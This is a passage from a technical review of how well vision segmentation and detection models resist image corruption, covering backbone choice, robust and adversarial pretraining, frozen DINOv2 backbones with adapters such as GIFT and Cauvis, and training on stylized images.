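To compute ADL, the training code takes the attention weights $A_i$ of each output token $i$, sets very small weights to zero to get $\hat{A}_i$, and measures how closely these match the average $\bar{A}$ over all $N$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat{A}_i \cdot \bar{A}}{\lVert\hat{A}_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar{A}\rVert}$$

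ADL is high when all tokens use the same inputs. Training adds its average over all layers to the ordinary loss. ADL adds nothing to the network, and TAP increases the network's computation by about 1%.

Guo and colleagues pretrained the modified networks on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on Cityscapes, and tested them on Cityscapes-C and on ACDC's real bad-weather and night scenes.

| Model | Clean Cityscapes | ACDC | Cityscapes-C |
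|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 41.6 | 39.4 |
| Swin-T | 78.1 | 56.3 | 47.3 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 82.4 | 62.0 | 65.8 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 82.2 | 60.6 | 67.3 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid with TAP | 82.7 | 62.7 | 69.2 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid with ADL | 82.4 | 63.1 | 69.4 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid with both | 82.9 | 63.6 | 69.7 |

The two remedies raise all three scores, which few robustness methods do. Adding TAP to ADL gains only 0.3 points on Cityscapes-C, which is too little to mean much because Guo and colleagues give a single figure per model. Zhou and colleagues measured the plain FAN-B-Hybrid at 66.9, so two reports of the same model differ by 0.4 points.

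Large architecture gains on synthetic corruptions can carry over to real weather, since SegFormer-B5 also beats DeepLabv3+ by 20 points in the ACDC column. Small gains are less reliable. FAN-B-Hybrid beats SegFormer-B5 by 1.5 points on Cityscapes-C but trails it by 1.4 on ACDC. FAN-B-Hybrid may still be the better choice for limited hardware, because its backbone has about 50 million parameters against 81 million for SegFormer-B5.

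Changing how FAN is pretrained brings a similar gain. *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling* (2024) uses one FAN to label individual image patches and trains a second FAN on those labels. This raised FAN-B-Hybrid's score on Cityscapes-C from 66.9 to 68.6, mostly through better results under noise, blur and JPEG compression. The score under snow fell from 54.8 to 54.1.

### Backbone, head and model size

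In the 2019 tests by Michaelis and colleagues, changing the detector's head left retention near 50%, while the larger ResNeXt-101 backbone raised it to 56.6%. Zhou and colleagues ran similar comparisons with newer backbones:

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 39.9 | 21.3 | 53.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 55.7% |
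| Mask R-CNN | DeiT-S | 40.0 | 26.9 | 67.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 46.0 | 29.3 | 63.7% |
| Mask R-CNN | FAN-S-Hybrid | 49.1 | 35.5 | 72.3% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | FAN-S-Hybrid | 53.3 | 38.7 | 72.6% |

Moving from Mask R-CNN to Cascade Mask R-CNN adds 4.2 points of clean AP and 3.2 of corrupted AP, but the share of clean AP retained under corruption barely changes. The backbone affects retention much more. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 have nearly identical clean AP, but DeiT-S loses 13 points to corruption and ResNet-50 loses almost 19.

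A head can also make a model less robust. Kamann and Rother replaced the pooling module of DeepLabv3+ with the Dense Prediction Cell, which an automatic search had selected for its accuracy on clean images. With the Xception-71 backbone, clean mIoU rose from 78.6 to 78.8, but the average over the 16 corruptions fell from 43.2 to 39.8. The drop was largest under the four kinds of noise. Under shot noise, for example, mIoU fell from 19.4 to 10.7. The search probably fitted the module too closely to clean images.

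*SemSegBench & DetecBench* also compares backbone types across its 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, again by worst-corruption score. In segmentation, models with transformer backbones handle corruption significantly better than those with convolutional backbones, and score slightly higher on clean images. Mask2Former, a segmentation head that works with either type, does better on clean images with a transformer. However, the benchmark counts InternImage as a transformer, although its main operation is a form of convolution. Because InternImage is one of the strongest models under corruption, this choice makes the transformer group look more robust than it otherwise would.

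In detection, transformers and convolutional networks have similar clean accuracy, and transformers are again more robust, except that ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, does about as well. Backbones matter more than heads here too. DINO and DDQ-DETR, two transformer-based detection heads, cope fairly well with corruption when they use a large Swin or ConvNeXt-B backbone and very badly when they use ResNet-50. The detection ranking is less precise than the one for segmentation. It also covers corruptions that imitate fog and motion blur in three dimensions, and nearly every detector fails on some of these, so most worst-case scores are close to zero.

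Across all these models, size correlates only moderately with robustness in detection and more weakly in segmentation, but the effect is much clearer within one family. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues found that from SegFormer B0 to B5, clean mIoU rose from 76.3 to 82.4, corrupted mIoU from 49.2 to 66.7, and retention from 64.5% to 80.9%. The largest gain was under noise, where the average rose from 34 to 64. The gain largely held on a second set of corruptions that look unlike the first, where B0 scored 43.1 and B5 scored 58.8. On corrupted ADE20K images, however, retention peaked at 77.6% with the middle-sized B3.

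Larger models are also slower. On full-size Cityscapes images, Xie and colleagues measured 15.2 images per second for B0 and 2.5 for B5. B5 was still about twice as fast as DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101, which processed 1.2 images per second.

### Is the architecture really the cause?

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture, because newer backbones usually come with better training recipes, sometimes with more pretraining data, and often with more parameters. *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (2023) makes this objection for classification, where researchers have compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters to a ViT-B with 86 million. If the recipe or the size were responsible for the benefit, better training could provide it without replacing the ResNet with a transformer.

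Zhou and colleagues tested part of this on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 38.8% of corrupted images right, and their best ViT-S, which is slightly smaller, got 58.0%. Retraining ResNet-50 with the ViT's recipe, which includes strong augmentations such as CutMix (pasting part of one image into another), raised its accuracy to 43.9%. Adding a simple form of channel attention and changing how the network shrinks its feature maps raised it to 52.1%. The recipe closed about a quarter of the gap, the design changes closed another four-tenths, and almost a third remained. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) also reports that architecture was the key factor for classifiers and that other training choices had only subtle effects.

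More pretraining data had a small effect in the same work. When Zhou and colleagues pretrained the largest FAN on ImageNet-22K instead of the much smaller ImageNet-1K, corrupted AP on COCO rose from 40.6 to 42.0 and clean AP from 54.1 to 55.1. A better pretraining set might matter more for other backbones.

To control for size, the next table compares models with backbones of 22 to 29 million parameters, all tested on the same 16 corruptions of Cityscapes. Zhou and colleagues trained the Swin, ConvNeXt, DeiT and SegFormer models and took the ResNet-50 scores from Kamann and Rother.

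| Backbone | Main operation | Clean mIoU | Corrupted mIoU | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 76.6 | 36.8 | 48.0% |
| Swin-T | Attention in windows | 78.1 | 47.3 | 60.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 79.0 | 54.4 | 68.9% |
| DeiT-S | Attention over the whole image | 76.0 | 55.4 | 72.9% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Attention with merged keys | 81.0 | 59.6 | 73.6% |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | Convolution, then attention | 81.5 | 66.4 | 81.5% |

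ConvNeXt-T has no self-attention, yet it beats Swin-T by 7 points on corrupted images and nearly matches DeiT-S. Most of the robustness gap between ResNet-50 and an early transformer can therefore be closed without attention. The four models with attention also differ widely, so whether a model is a transformer is a poor predictor of its robustness.

Attention probably improves robustness. FAN-S-Hybrid, which uses ConvNeXt blocks in its first two stages and attention in the later ones, scores 12 points higher than ConvNeXt-T, and comparing the two comes fairly close to isolating the effect of attention in those later stages. Differences in training could explain some of that lead. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues measured Swin-T at 51.6 on corrupted Cityscapes images, 4.3 points above the figure Zhou and colleagues reported for nominally the same model.

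Results are similar for object detection in aerial photographs. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) compares ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin backbones in a single detector. ConvNeXt and Swin made the detector more robust than ResNet did, but neither improved results on clean images. This makes the robustness gain harder to attribute to a generally better network, though the backbones also had different pretrained weights, which may have contributed.

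State-space models are a newer alternative to both types. They process image patches as a sequence and carry a running summary from patch to patch, so their compute grows in proportion to the number of patches. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) reports that two sizes of VMamba, a state-space backbone, beat the matching Swin models across corruptions of ADE20K images, with a similar trend in detection. VMamba also does well on clean images. Swin is a weak baseline that ConvNeXt and SegFormer also beat, so the result doesn't show that state-space backbones can match SegFormer or FAN.

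Why SegFormer and FAN are more robust than ResNet matters little to a developer who can choose any architecture. It matters more to someone who has to keep a convolutional backbone, perhaps because the chip in the vehicle runs convolutions faster. In that case, the evidence suggests replacing ResNet with ConvNeXt. Retraining ResNet may not be enough, because *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) reports that an ordinary Swin kept more of its robustness after full fine-tuning than convolutional networks specially trained to resist corruption.

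## Choosing the pretrained weights and how far to fine-tune them

A developer who has to keep a ResNet can still change the weights that training starts from. Researchers have released ResNet-50 weights pretrained on ImageNet with ANT, DeepAugment and similar methods, and loading them instead of the ordinary weights takes no extra compute. But each step of fine-tuning, which is usually done on clean images, moves the weights further from the values that made the classifier robust.

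### Robust classifiers as frozen backbones

In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani tested how much ImageNet robustness carries over to detection and segmentation. They compared three ResNet-50 backbones: one with ordinary ImageNet weights, one pretrained with ANT, and one pretrained with both DeepAugment and AugMix. They also tested a Swin-T of similar size (28 million parameters against 25 million) without robustness training. On COCO they used a Mask R-CNN head, and on ADE20K they used UPerNet, a segmentation head that merges feature maps of several resolutions.

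They first froze the backbones and trained only the heads, so the heads received exactly the features learned for classification. The table shows the percentage of its clean score that each model lost under corruption, so lower is better. The last column is calculated from the others, with each group weighted by its number of corruptions.

| Test set | Frozen backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | All 15 |
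|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | ResNet-50, ordinary | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 29.3 |
| COCO | ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 23.9 |
| COCO | ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| COCO | Swin-T, ordinary | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 | 21.3 |
| ADE20K | ResNet-50, ordinary | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| ADE20K | ResNet-50, ANT | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 20.1 |
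| ADE20K | ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| ADE20K | Swin-T, ordinary | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 17.2 |

Robustness from pretraining clearly carries over to detection and segmentation when the backbone stays frozen. Pretraining with DeepAugment and AugMix cuts the average performance loss under corruption from 29% to 18% on both datasets. The protection is specific to the corruptions used in pretraining. ANT, which trains the classifier on generated noise, cuts the loss under noise on ADE20K from 49.0% to 17.8% but doesn't change the loss under weather corruptions.

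These losses are much smaller than the 50% that Michaelis and colleagues measured for detectors with an ordinary ResNet-50 on COCO. Yamada and Otani's formula averages over corruption types but not severities, so they probably tested at one fairly mild severity. Their figures are good for comparing the four backbones, but not for comparison with mPC scores from other papers.

Freezing a ResNet also lowers accuracy on clean images, because its features were learned for classification and the head alone cannot adapt them. Most developers therefore fine-tune the whole network.

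### What full fine-tuning changes

When Yamada and Otani trained all the weights, the two robust ResNets still lost less performance under corruption than the ordinary ResNet on COCO and ADE20K, so robust weights are worth loading even when all of them will be fine-tuned. Swin-T lost the least on both datasets, although the ResNet pretrained with DeepAugment and AugMix had beaten it on ImageNet-C and, with frozen backbones, on COCO.

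Yamada and Otani's explanation is that augmentation adds robustness by changing the values of the weights, which fine-tuning can overwrite, whereas an architecture's contribution comes from how its layers are connected, which fine-tuning doesn't change. The change of order on COCO fits this explanation, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of the training settings. They trained Swin-T with the settings published for Swin and the ResNets with the default settings of mmdetection and its sister library for segmentation, so some of Swin-T's lead may come from better settings. They also tested only two architectures.

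Robust weights gave no benefit on a third task, classifying the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10. After full fine-tuning, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust of the four models. Because a gain on one dataset may not carry over to another, a developer with unusual images should run the comparison again.

The amount of pretraining data matters too, at least for larger transformers. Yamada and Otani fine-tuned three sizes of Swin and found that larger models generally lost less performance under corruption. But when pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the largest model, Swin-B, lost more than the medium-sized Swin-S and was no better on clean images. With weights from the larger ImageNet-22K, Swin-B lost less than Swin-S.

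### A lower learning rate keeps retention, at a price

If fine-tuning overwrites robust weights, a lower learning rate should overwrite them less. Yamada and Otani tested this on a ResNet-50 at three learning rates, with the same amount of computation for each. Their text describes backbones pretrained with PRIME, but a figure caption places PRIME in the fine-tuning stage, so it isn't quite clear which robustness they were trying to preserve.

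With a lower learning rate, the models lost a smaller percentage of their clean score under corruption, but their clean scores were lower. On COCO, their AP on corrupted images was lower too, so a developer who compared only the percentage lost would have chosen a detector that was worse on both clean and corrupted images.

The fixed training budget may explain part of this, because a network that takes small steps needs more of them to learn the new task. Longer training at a low rate might keep the robustness and recover the clean score, but it would also give the weights more time to drift from their pretrained values. Yamada and Otani did not resolve this question.

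### Adversarially trained weights

Adversarial training is another way to make a classifier robust. An ordinary classifier minimises its average loss $\mathcal{L}$ over images $x$ with labels $y$. An adversarially trained one minimises the loss on the worst slightly altered version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

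Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\delta$ is the alteration to the image, whose overall size is at most $\varepsilon$. Each training step searches for a $\delta$ that raises the loss under the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the classifier more resistant to such attacks but less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images.

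Despite that lower accuracy, these weights can be a good starting point for other tasks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, fine-tuned detectors with ResNet-50 backbones on clean images. On Pascal VOC, they compared one ordinary backbone with twelve adversarially trained ones, each with a different $\varepsilon$. On COCO, they compared one ordinary backbone with three adversarially trained ones on both boxes and masks, averaging four runs of each. The adversarially trained backbones generally gave higher AP, and the best of them beat the ordinary backbone on every task.

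Comparing the best of twelve adversarially trained models with a single ordinary one somewhat favours adversarial training. But the researchers used default detector settings, and their classification results point the same way. With all weights fine-tuned, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 86.2% with ordinary pretraining and 89.2% with adversarial pretraining. The researchers suggest that adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint patterns that people ignore and so leaves it with more useful features, but they say this still needs confirming.

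Yamada and Otani fully fine-tuned four of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models released by Salman and colleagues, with $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, on COCO and ADE20K. The model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ had been the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C, but after fine-tuning it lost the largest share of its score to corruption on both datasets. The models with larger $\varepsilon$ lost a smaller share, but they also started from lower clean scores. The ranking on ImageNet-C therefore did not predict the ranking as detectors, and Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help transfer corruption robustness.

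The two studies measure different things. Salman and colleagues tested their detectors on clean images, where good general features are enough. Corruption robustness requires features that stay stable when the image changes a lot, and adversarial training covers only tiny changes. In a 224×224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, an alteration with $\varepsilon = 5$ shifts a typical value by about 0.013. Going by the PSNR that Becker and colleagues measured on COCO, Gaussian noise at severity 3 shifts it by about 0.16, twelve times as much.

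The studies also seem to disagree about clean accuracy, but they made different comparisons. Yamada and Otani compared adversarially trained models with each other and saw clean accuracy fall as $\varepsilon$ rose, whereas Salman and colleagues compared their best adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. Weights trained with a small $\varepsilon$ could well beat ordinary weights while those trained with a large $\varepsilon$ do worse. In the classification tests, the best $\varepsilon$ was 1 for CIFAR-100 and 3 for CIFAR-10, but about ten times smaller for most other datasets.

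### Weights from Stylized-ImageNet

Pretraining on stylized images gives a similarly modest gain on COCO. Michaelis and colleagues pretrained backbones on ordinary ImageNet, on Stylized-ImageNet, or on both, and then trained Faster R-CNN on clean photographs. They also tried pretraining on both sets and then continuing on ordinary ImageNet before training the detector.

| Pretraining images | VOC clean | VOC corrupted | COCO clean | COCO corrupted |
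|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.9 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 15.5 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 75.1 | 48.2 | 29.8 | 15.3 |
| Both | 78.0 | 50.6 | 31.1 | 16.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 79.0 | 48.9 | 32.3 | 16.2 |

Corrupted AP on COCO rises from 15.5 to at most 16.2, but clean AP also rises by 0.5 points, which matches most of that gain. With one run per model, part of the 0.7-point gain could also be chance. Pretraining on Stylized-ImageNet alone makes the COCO detector worse on both clean and corrupted images. The baselines are lower than the 18.2 reported elsewhere for COCO because these detectors don't combine feature maps of several resolutions.

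The gain reaches 4.9 points on Pascal VOC. VOC has far fewer training images than COCO, so fine-tuning may have changed the weights less, though VOC's looser scoring could also contribute. With an ordinary backbone, Michaelis and colleagues gained more on both datasets by stylizing the detector's own training images (2.2 points on COCO and 7.6 on VOC).

### Large backbones that stay frozen

Freezing the backbone is much more attractive when it is large and was pretrained on a wide range of images. DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that Meta trained without labels on a very large image collection, mainly by training them to produce matching features for different crops of the same photograph. DINOv2-Large has about 300 million parameters, twelve times as many as ResNet-50. DINOv2 is unrelated to the DINO detection head.

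The usual way to adapt such a model is to freeze its weights and train a small added module, called an adapter. LoRA, a widely used adapter, adds the product of two much smaller matrices to each frozen weight matrix. Rein, designed for segmentation models that must work in unfamiliar places, inserts learned tokens between the layers. It compares each image patch with these tokens and uses the result to correct the patch's features.

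*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Cauvis, an adapter designed to stop detectors from using shortcuts such as colour. The paper demonstrates the problem with buses and trucks, which are often white. Raising the share of white trucks in the training images from 75% to 90% increased AP for trucks by 4.2% on test images with the same bias but reduced it by 21% on unbiased ones.

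In each layer, Cauvis lets learned vectors called prompts interact with the image features through attention. The result passes through two branches. One is a small network whose outputs, between 0 and 1, act as gates. The other converts the features into spatial frequencies and keeps only the high ones, which carry outlines and fine detail.

Li and colleagues argue that this removes misleading features in the sense of causal inference. They assume that the strongest components of the attention weights reflect real causes and the weak ones reflect chance associations. That is doubtful, because in a training set where 90% of trucks are white, colour may well produce a strong component. The causal account explains why they designed Cauvis this way, but the evidence that it works has to come from the test scores.

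### Separating the backbone from the adapter

*GIFT* builds on the same frozen backbone, and its results can be used to separate the two contributions. Every model in the table uses Faster R-CNN and trains on clean Cityscapes images. The ResNet-50 scores come from Lee and colleagues, whose method OA-DG combines object-aware augmentation with extra training losses. SoMA is an adapter that changes only the weaker components of each frozen weight matrix. *GIFT* (2026) lists all six models, and the retention column is calculated from the other two columns.

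| Model | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 42.2 | 15.4 | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 with OA-DG | 43.4 | 21.8 | 50.2% |
| DINOv2-Large, frozen | 44.0 | 29.3 | 66.6% |
| DINOv2-Large with SoMA | 53.5 | 34.2 | 63.9% |
| DINOv2-Large with Cauvis | 54.6 | 35.6 | 65.2% |
| DINOv2-Large with GIFT | 62.7 | 43.5 | 69.4% |

Replacing the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with a frozen DINOv2-Large adds 13.9 points on corrupted images and only 1.8 on clean ones. The improvement is largest where ResNet-50 fails almost completely. AP rises from 0.5 to 14.5 under Gaussian noise and from 2.2 to 25.2 under snow, but only from 40.1 to 42.1 under elastic transform.

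The adapters mostly make the detector better in general, because they fit the frozen features to the task of finding cars and pedestrians. Cauvis adds 6.3 points on corrupted images and 10.6 on clean ones, so retention falls slightly. GIFT adds 14.2 points on corrupted images and 18.7 on clean ones, and retention rises by less than three points. The detector's ability to keep its clean score under corruption comes mostly from the backbone. Even with GIFT, AP under Gaussian noise is 23.2, little more than a third of the clean score.

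Li and colleagues found the same pattern on corrupted BDD100K images. Cauvis raised clean AP from 53.2 to 55.3 and corrupted AP by almost the same amount, from 41.3 to 43.6.

The exact sizes of the gains on Cityscapes are uncertain:

- *GIFT* and Li and colleagues state that they measure AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Lee and colleagues follow the benchmark of Michaelis and colleagues, which scores Cityscapes with the stricter COCO average and so gives lower numbers. If the table mixes the two measures, it exaggerates the step from ResNet-50 to DINOv2.
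- Li and colleagues label their corrupted scores "level-5" in the table caption but describe five severities in the text. If they tested only the strongest severity, the table understates that step.
- The score for frozen DINOv2 is the one that Li and colleagues reported, and they used a batch size of 64 for Faster R-CNN. GIFT trained with a batch size of 2. Both ran 12 passes over the data at the same learning rate, so GIFT made 32 times as many weight updates. The baseline may simply have been undertrained, which would inflate GIFT's lead over it.

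The fairest comparison for GIFT is with SoMA, which GIFT's developers retrained under their own settings. GIFT scores 9.2 points higher on clean images and 9.3 points higher on corrupted ones.

The Diverse Weather Dataset, the second driving dataset that Lee and colleagues used, avoids the first two problems because it has no severity levels and researchers normally score it at the 0.5 threshold. Detectors train on clear daytime images. Averaged over the four night, rain and fog conditions, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 scores 27.9, and OA-DG raises this to 31.8. Frozen DINOv2-Large reaches 52.1, Cauvis 54.1 and GIFT 57.0. The backbone therefore accounts for 24.2 of the 29.1 points between Faster R-CNN and GIFT. However, a collection as large as DINOv2's almost certainly includes photographs taken at night and in rain, so these conditions are probably new only to the head and the adapter.

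### How GIFT changes the weights

GIFT's developers start from the idea that the relations between features, such as the angles between them, hold much of what makes DINOv2 robust, and that careless fine-tuning distorts these relations. They therefore restrict how the weights can change. For a learned vector $v$ of length 1, the matrix

$$H = I - 2vv^{\top}$$

is a Householder reflection, which mirrors every vector in the plane perpendicular to $v$. Mirroring changes neither lengths nor angles. GIFT multiplies six such matrices into one matrix $R$ and applies it to a frozen weight matrix $W$. The new weights are

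$$W_{\mathrm{new}} = W + \mu\, g \odot (RW - W) + \lambda\, S W$$

where $g$ sets how much of the change each output channel receives, $S$ strengthens or weakens whole channels, and $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are learned numbers. GIFT does this for the query, key, value and output matrices in the last 16 of 24 layers. Each of these 64 matrices needs six reflection vectors, one gate vector and one scaling vector of 1,024 numbers, which comes to about 0.52 million trainable parameters. Rein needs 2.99 million.

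It is less clear how much of the gain comes from preserving angles. *GIFT* acknowledges that the final weights don't preserve them exactly, because of the gates and the scaling term. On Cityscapes-C, the reflections and gates alone reach 37.6, and the full method, which adds the scaling term, reaches 43.5. The paper also measures how much each adapter disturbs the relations between DINOv2's features. Cauvis disturbs them much more than LoRA does, yet it scores 57.5 on the Diverse Weather Dataset to LoRA's 54.9 when both use the DINO head. Preserving the relations may help, but it can't be the only thing that matters.

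### Which backbone to freeze

The choice of frozen weights affects AP far more than the choice of adapter. *GIFT* compares three backbones on the Diverse Weather Dataset, all with the DINO detection head. EVA02-Large was trained to predict hidden parts of images, and SAM-Huge is the image encoder of the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects that a user points to. The table gives the average AP over the four unseen conditions.

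| Backbone | Frozen | With Rein | With Cauvis | With GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-Large | 40.0 | 46.1 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| SAM-Huge | 46.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| DINOv2-Large | 54.1 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 59.4 |

DINOv2-Large without any adapter beats the other two backbones, each with its best adapter. SAM-Huge is roughly twice as large, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Neither *GIFT* nor Li and colleagues include DINOv3, Meta's 2025 successor to DINOv2, in this comparison.

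An adapter can also lower accuracy. Li and colleagues applied VPT, which adds learned tokens to the input of every layer, to SAM-Huge. Average AP over all five conditions, including clear daytime, fell from 50.9 to 44.9, though the same method helped DINOv2 and EVA02.

The segmentation results for these adapters measure robustness to a change of place and camera, not to noise or blur. With a model trained on Cityscapes, Rein scores 63.5 mIoU on BDD100K and 74.0 on Mapillary, a collection of street photographs from around the world. GIFT scores 67.4 and 76.7, and SoMA is within half a point of GIFT on both. When the training images come from a video game, SoMA is more than three points ahead of GIFT on Cityscapes and Mapillary but slightly behind it on BDD100K.

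The main drawback is speed. In the tests of *GIFT* on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, a detector processed 5.2 images per second with GIFT, 6.3 with LoRA and 2.8 with Cauvis. Because GIFT only alters weights, a developer could remove its overhead by computing the new weights once after training, but DINOv2-Large would still be too slow for many vehicles.

### A procedure for fine-tuning

The right amount of fine-tuning depends on the backbone, and a frozen run is the best reference for finding it.

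1. Train only the head on the frozen backbone. Record clean AP or mIoU and the score for each of the four extra corruptions that the benchmark provides for tuning. This run shows how robust the pretrained features are before anything can overwrite them.
2. With a ResNet or a small Swin, load the most robust weights available and fine-tune everything. Try at least three learning rates. For their COCO ResNets, Yamada and Otani tried 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and settled on 0.04, but the best value depends on the batch size and the optimiser. Choose the run with the highest corrupted score among those with acceptable clean accuracy, and ignore retention at this stage.
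3. With a backbone the size of DINOv2-Large, keep the pretrained weights frozen and add an adapter if the clean score is too low. The Cauvis and GIFT experiments both used a learning rate of 0.0001 with the AdamW optimiser for 12 passes. GIFT's scores were best with between 16 and 24 of the 24 layers adapted, so the first third can stay untouched. Give the frozen baseline the same batch size and the same number of updates.
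4. Compare the fine-tuned model with the frozen one on each corruption. Lost robustness shows as a clean score that rises while the score under noise stays flat or falls. Speckle noise is the most useful of the four to watch, because noise is where robust and ordinary ResNet weights differ most on ADE20K.

If the fine-tuned model scores lower under noise than the frozen model, the first thing to try is a lower learning rate with more passes over the data. Another option is to freeze only the early layers, since noise reaches them first, but none of these studies tested this on a ResNet.

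## Training on stylized images

Michaelis and colleagues found that adding stylized copies of the detector's training images to the originals improved robustness to corruption more than pretraining the backbone on Stylized-ImageNet. The copies keep the originals' boxes and masks, so the method needs no new labels.

### How AdaIN repaints a photograph

The repainting uses adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a method from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. It gives one image the colours and texture of another, here a painting. The photograph $c$ and the painting $s$ both pass through $f$, the frozen early layers of VGG-19, an older ImageNet classifier. The output has many channels, and each channel records how strongly one kind of pattern, such as diagonal strokes, appears at each place. AdaIN then computes

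$$z = \sigma(f(s))\,\frac{f(c)-\mu(f(c))}{\sigma(f(c))}+\mu(f(s))$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel over all positions. A second network, the decoder, turns $z$ back into an image. Its training penalises two things: a change in the content when $f$ processes the new image, and a mismatch between the channel statistics of the new image and those of the painting.

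Suppose a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6 at three places in the photograph, and in the painting it has a mean of 10 and twice the spread. AdaIN changes the values to 6, 10 and 14. All three values are higher, but the largest is still in the same place. A car therefore stays where it was, with new colours and brushwork, and its box and mask still apply.

The usual source of styles is Painter by Numbers, a Kaggle collection of 79,433 paintings. Michaelis and colleagues give each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting at full strength. AdaIN is nearly a thousand times faster than the older method, which optimised every image separately. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.16 seconds per image on one graphics card. At that speed, the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes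 take about eight minutes.

The labels fit the stylized copies only approximately, because the decoder redraws every edge. The copies can also contain unintended corruptions. Kamann and Rother, in *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020), stylized Cityscapes images and found them clearly noisier than the originals. A network trained on them might therefore resist noise simply because its training images were noisy.

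### Standard, stylized and combined training

Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN for boxes and Mask R-CNN for masks in three ways: on the original images, on stylized copies only, and on both together. Each cell in the table gives AP on clean images, then AP on corrupted images (mPC).

| Test set and output | Standard | Stylized only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, boxes | 80.5 / 48.6 | 68.0 / 50.0 | 80.4 / 56.2 |
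| COCO, boxes | 36.3 / 18.2 | 21.5 / 14.1 | 34.6 / 20.4 |
| Cityscapes, boxes | 36.4 / 12.2 | 28.5 / 14.7 | 36.3 / 17.2 |
| COCO, masks | 34.2 / 16.9 | 20.5 / 13.2 | 32.9 / 19.0 |
| Cityscapes, masks | 32.7 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 11.3 | 32.1 / 14.9 |

Training on both the original images and their stylized copies gives the highest corrupted AP in every row. It barely lowers clean AP for VOC and Cityscapes boxes, but lowers it by 1.7 points for COCO boxes. Training on stylized copies alone always lowers clean AP by far more than it raises corrupted AP, and on COCO it lowers both.

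The mask results follow the box results closely, although Michaelis and colleagues expected that shifted contours might harm the masks. On Cityscapes, combined training adds 4.9 points for masks and 5.0 for boxes. At the accuracy these models reach, small errors along the outlines apparently don't matter much.

It isn't clear why COCO gains least. Its 80 classes include animals and food, which a network may recognise largely by texture and colour, so repainting may remove more useful information from COCO images than from street scenes. COCO also has far more training images than the other two datasets, so its detectors may have benefited less from extra variety.

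### Does the doubled training set explain the gain?

Michaelis and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs on the combined set of standard and stylized images as on the standard images alone (12 on COCO and VOC, 64 on Cityscapes). Because the combined set is twice as large, the detector trained on it received twice as many weight updates. They report no run with equal numbers of updates.

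Extra training alone should raise clean AP, but combined training never did. In the same paper, detectors with better backbones gained roughly as many points on corrupted images as on clean ones. If longer training worked the same way, it would have to add about 5 points of clean AP on Cityscapes to explain the 5.0-point gain under corruption, which seems unlikely after 64 passes. Detectors trained only on stylized copies made exactly as many updates as the standard ones, and they still scored 1.4 points higher under corruption on VOC and 2.5 points higher on Cityscapes, despite being much worse on clean images.

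The COCO results are harder to interpret. Training on stylized copies alone lowers both scores, and 12 passes is a short schedule, so the extra updates in combined training could account for a good part of its 2.2-point gain. Without them, the loss on clean images could also be larger. Training on the combined set for half as many passes would settle the question with little compute.

### Fog, rain and night

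Combined training raised AP by at most one point in BDD100K's real rain, snow and night scenes. It lowered AP only slightly in clear weather, from 27.8 to 27.7, and left it unchanged at 30.0 in daylight.

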